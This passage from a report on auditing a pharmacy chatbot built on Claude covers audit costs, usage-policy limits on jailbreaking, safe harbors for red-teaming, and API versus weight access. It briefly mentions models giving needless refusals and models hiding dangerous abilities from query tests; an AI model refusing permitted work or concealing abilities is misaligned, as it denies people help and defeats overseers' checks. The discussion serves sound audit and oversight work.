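Methods that work through a text API are cheaper, but scoring the answers can cost more than generating them. Generating five candidate answers costs $0.07. If Safety Game scores them with repeated yes-or-no questions, it could need another 240 judge calls per message, which would add $1.68 with Opus 5.5 or about $0.04 with Haiku 5.5. A plain filter that sends each answer to Haiku once would cost $1.75 a day for all 10,000 messages.

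Customers also have to wait. If each answer takes five seconds, requesting five candidates at the same time takes little longer than requesting one. Each round of the three-round search depends on the one before, so the search would take at least 15 seconds. It would take more than four minutes if the queries ran one after another.

Spending limits matter more than speed limits for a one-time search. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 400,000 output tokens a minute as the lowest standard limit for Opus 5.5, enough for 800 answers of 500 tokens. But the entry tier caps spending at $500 a month, and the next tier caps it at $1,000. An auditor on the entry tier could buy about 35,700 queries without reasoning before access paused until the next month, so the largest SURF search would exceed the cap at the standard price. New customers may start with lower limits. An auditor who plans a large test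 should ask for a higher tier well in advance.

### What the terms of use allow

An outsider also needs permission for some of this work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from bypassing its guardrails without prior authorization, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection. It also forbids using a second account to get around a ban. A blocked request isn't by itself a violation, but if Anthropic suspects one, it may warn the customer or throttle, suspend or end access.

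These rules put auditors in an awkward position because they need authorization from the company whose model they are testing to run an automated search for jailbreaks, which clearly bypasses safeguards. Asking about a child's dose in an ordinary parent's words probably doesn't bypass any.

The policy also requires authorization to train an AI model on Claude's outputs. That could cover two of the more promising methods for a deployer: training a guide model on the results of its advice, and training a dose classifier on Claude's answers after pharmacists have labeled them. The pharmacy should ask before doing either, or train the classifier on answers its own staff wrote.

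The most important rule for the pharmacy covers individual advice on medication, "including dose", which Anthropic classes as high-risk. A qualified person must review such advice before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and the recipient must know that AI produced it. If the pharmacy's chatbot runs on a Claude model and gives a parent a dose without a pharmacist's review, it breaks Anthropic's rules as well as the pharmacy's own. A system prompt that lowers the rate of such answers from 2% to 1% still leaves the product non-compliant.

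Both companies offer wider access to approved customers. Anthropic may adjust its safeguards for customers verified through its cybersecurity and life sciences programs. OpenAI requires approval for its Daybreak cybersecurity models and for a version of Astra configured for legal work. A patient-safety group that wants to test a shop's chatbot may not fit any of these programs.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

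*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing faults. The technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from termination. The company should not be the only judge of good faith, because a researcher could then lose protection by finding something embarrassing. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time left that judgment to the company alone.

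The study examined seven leading developers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the findings, concludes that none offered comprehensive protection and that companies often blocked safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who reported flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extends the proposal, calling for standard flaw reports and a center to pass them on to every affected developer. Such a center would be useful for faults that models from several companies share, such as the needless refusals the SURF searches found.

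Auditors now have some legal protection, but only when they test the systems of companies that have agreed to it. In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects organizations with security researchers, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized and, SecurityBrief UK reports, not to take legal action against the researchers.

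Criminal law protects conventional security research more than AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the US Justice Department stopped seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law four years earlier. That policy doesn't oblige a company to keep an auditor's account open. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed that Congress create a legal safe harbor for generative AI research and fund rewards for people who find safety faults.

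Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agreed not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. The chapter covers systemic risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, so it may not protect an evaluator who studies a model's answers about paracetamol doses.

### Are queries enough for an audit?

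Even with permission, an auditor may not be able to learn enough through an API. Casper and colleagues argue that query tests show how a system answered particular questions but give little insight into why, so the auditor can't tell how far the results extend to other questions. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to find failures faster, look for their causes inside the model, and fine-tune a copy to check whether safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see records of how the developer built and tested the model, to help them decide where to look.

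Angell and colleagues' work on rare failures supports this, because they needed far fewer samples when they had access to the model's internals.

Developers worry that wider access would leak weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could use the weights on the company's premises or through controlled software, without taking a copy. Another reply is that audits should test the finished product, because that is what customers use. An auditor with only the weights of the pharmacy's model couldn't measure how often the chatbot gives a dose with its system prompt and filters in place.

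With queries alone, an auditor can prove that a fault exists or, using a random sample of real traffic, measure how often it occurs. But an auditor can't use ordinary queries to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model may refuse to display it. Queries may be enough to check a minor update to a model that has already had a deeper review, but they are much less adequate for a new model with abilities nobody has seen before.

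The best-placed auditors now have far more than API access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Syzov's report for InternetUA (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

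Redactions like these have already limited what outside readers can check in one assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose when they rested on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers can't check which one is right. An audit of medical answers would probably touch fewer trade secrets than an audit of research methods, so it might lose less evidence to redaction.

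A test through the API is shallower, but the auditor can publish every question and answer, and anyone with a few hundred dollars can repeat it while the model is still available. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic.

In July 2026, METR set out the questions that an outside investigation should answer after an AI agent acts against human intent, and the access it might need, which goes beyond the model itself. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include expertise and independence, and independence rules out owning shares in the company under review. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that the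 company chooses whom to admit. Most outside auditors will continue to work through the API, where they need less cooperation from the company but can learn less.

### Changing a prompt under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets different duties for the provider of a general-purpose model and for companies that build systems on it. Under the Act, a "deployer" is an organization that uses an AI system. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name would normally count as the provider of that system, and must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI.

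A company can also become the provider of a model by modifying someone else's. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A company that becomes a provider this way has provider duties only for its modification.

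Writing prompts, filtering answers and choosing among them involve no training of the model, so they don't count towards the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near it either. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

By the same rule, training Llama 3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens took Meta about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 500,000 times the computation in the pharmacy's fine-tuning run.

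The pharmacy is responsible for the safety of the chatbot it built, even if it stays below the threshold. If it intends the chatbot to recommend doses, EU rules on medical devices may also apply.

### Other ways to get a fix

Asking the provider for a fix takes little time or money. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful outputs by email and through feedback buttons in its products. But the provider decides whether and when to act, and a fault that is serious for a pharmacy may be a low priority for the provider. The pharmacy should report the fault and patch its chatbot in the meantime.

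Managed fine-tuning could train the model to refer people to a pharmacist without an instruction in every prompt. But OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, so a new customer would have to find another provider. Fine-tuning also leaves the customer dependent on which models the provider offers and when it retires them. The pharmacy would still need an output filter, because trained behavior can fail just as an instruction can.

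An open-weight model gives the pharmacy much more control. The pharmacy can compute gradients, read log-probabilities, optimize embeddings and keep the same version for as long as it likes, and no provider can suspend its account. Auditors can do the same work if the pharmacy gives them access. But the pharmacy has to host and secure the model itself, loses any safety classifiers that came with the closed service, and has to check that the new model answers its customers' questions well enough.

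Moving to a model on a rented server may not save the pharmacy money. Suppose a suitable server rents for $3 an hour, or about $2,160 for a 30-day month. At 10,000 messages a day, the pharmacy would pay about $4,200 a month for Opus 5.5 without reasoning, but only about $105 for Haiku 5.5. If Haiku is good enough for questions about opening hours and tablets, the pharmacy would be paying about $2,000 more a month for control over the weights. It might be better to spend that money on a filter and a pharmacist who answers the dosing questions.
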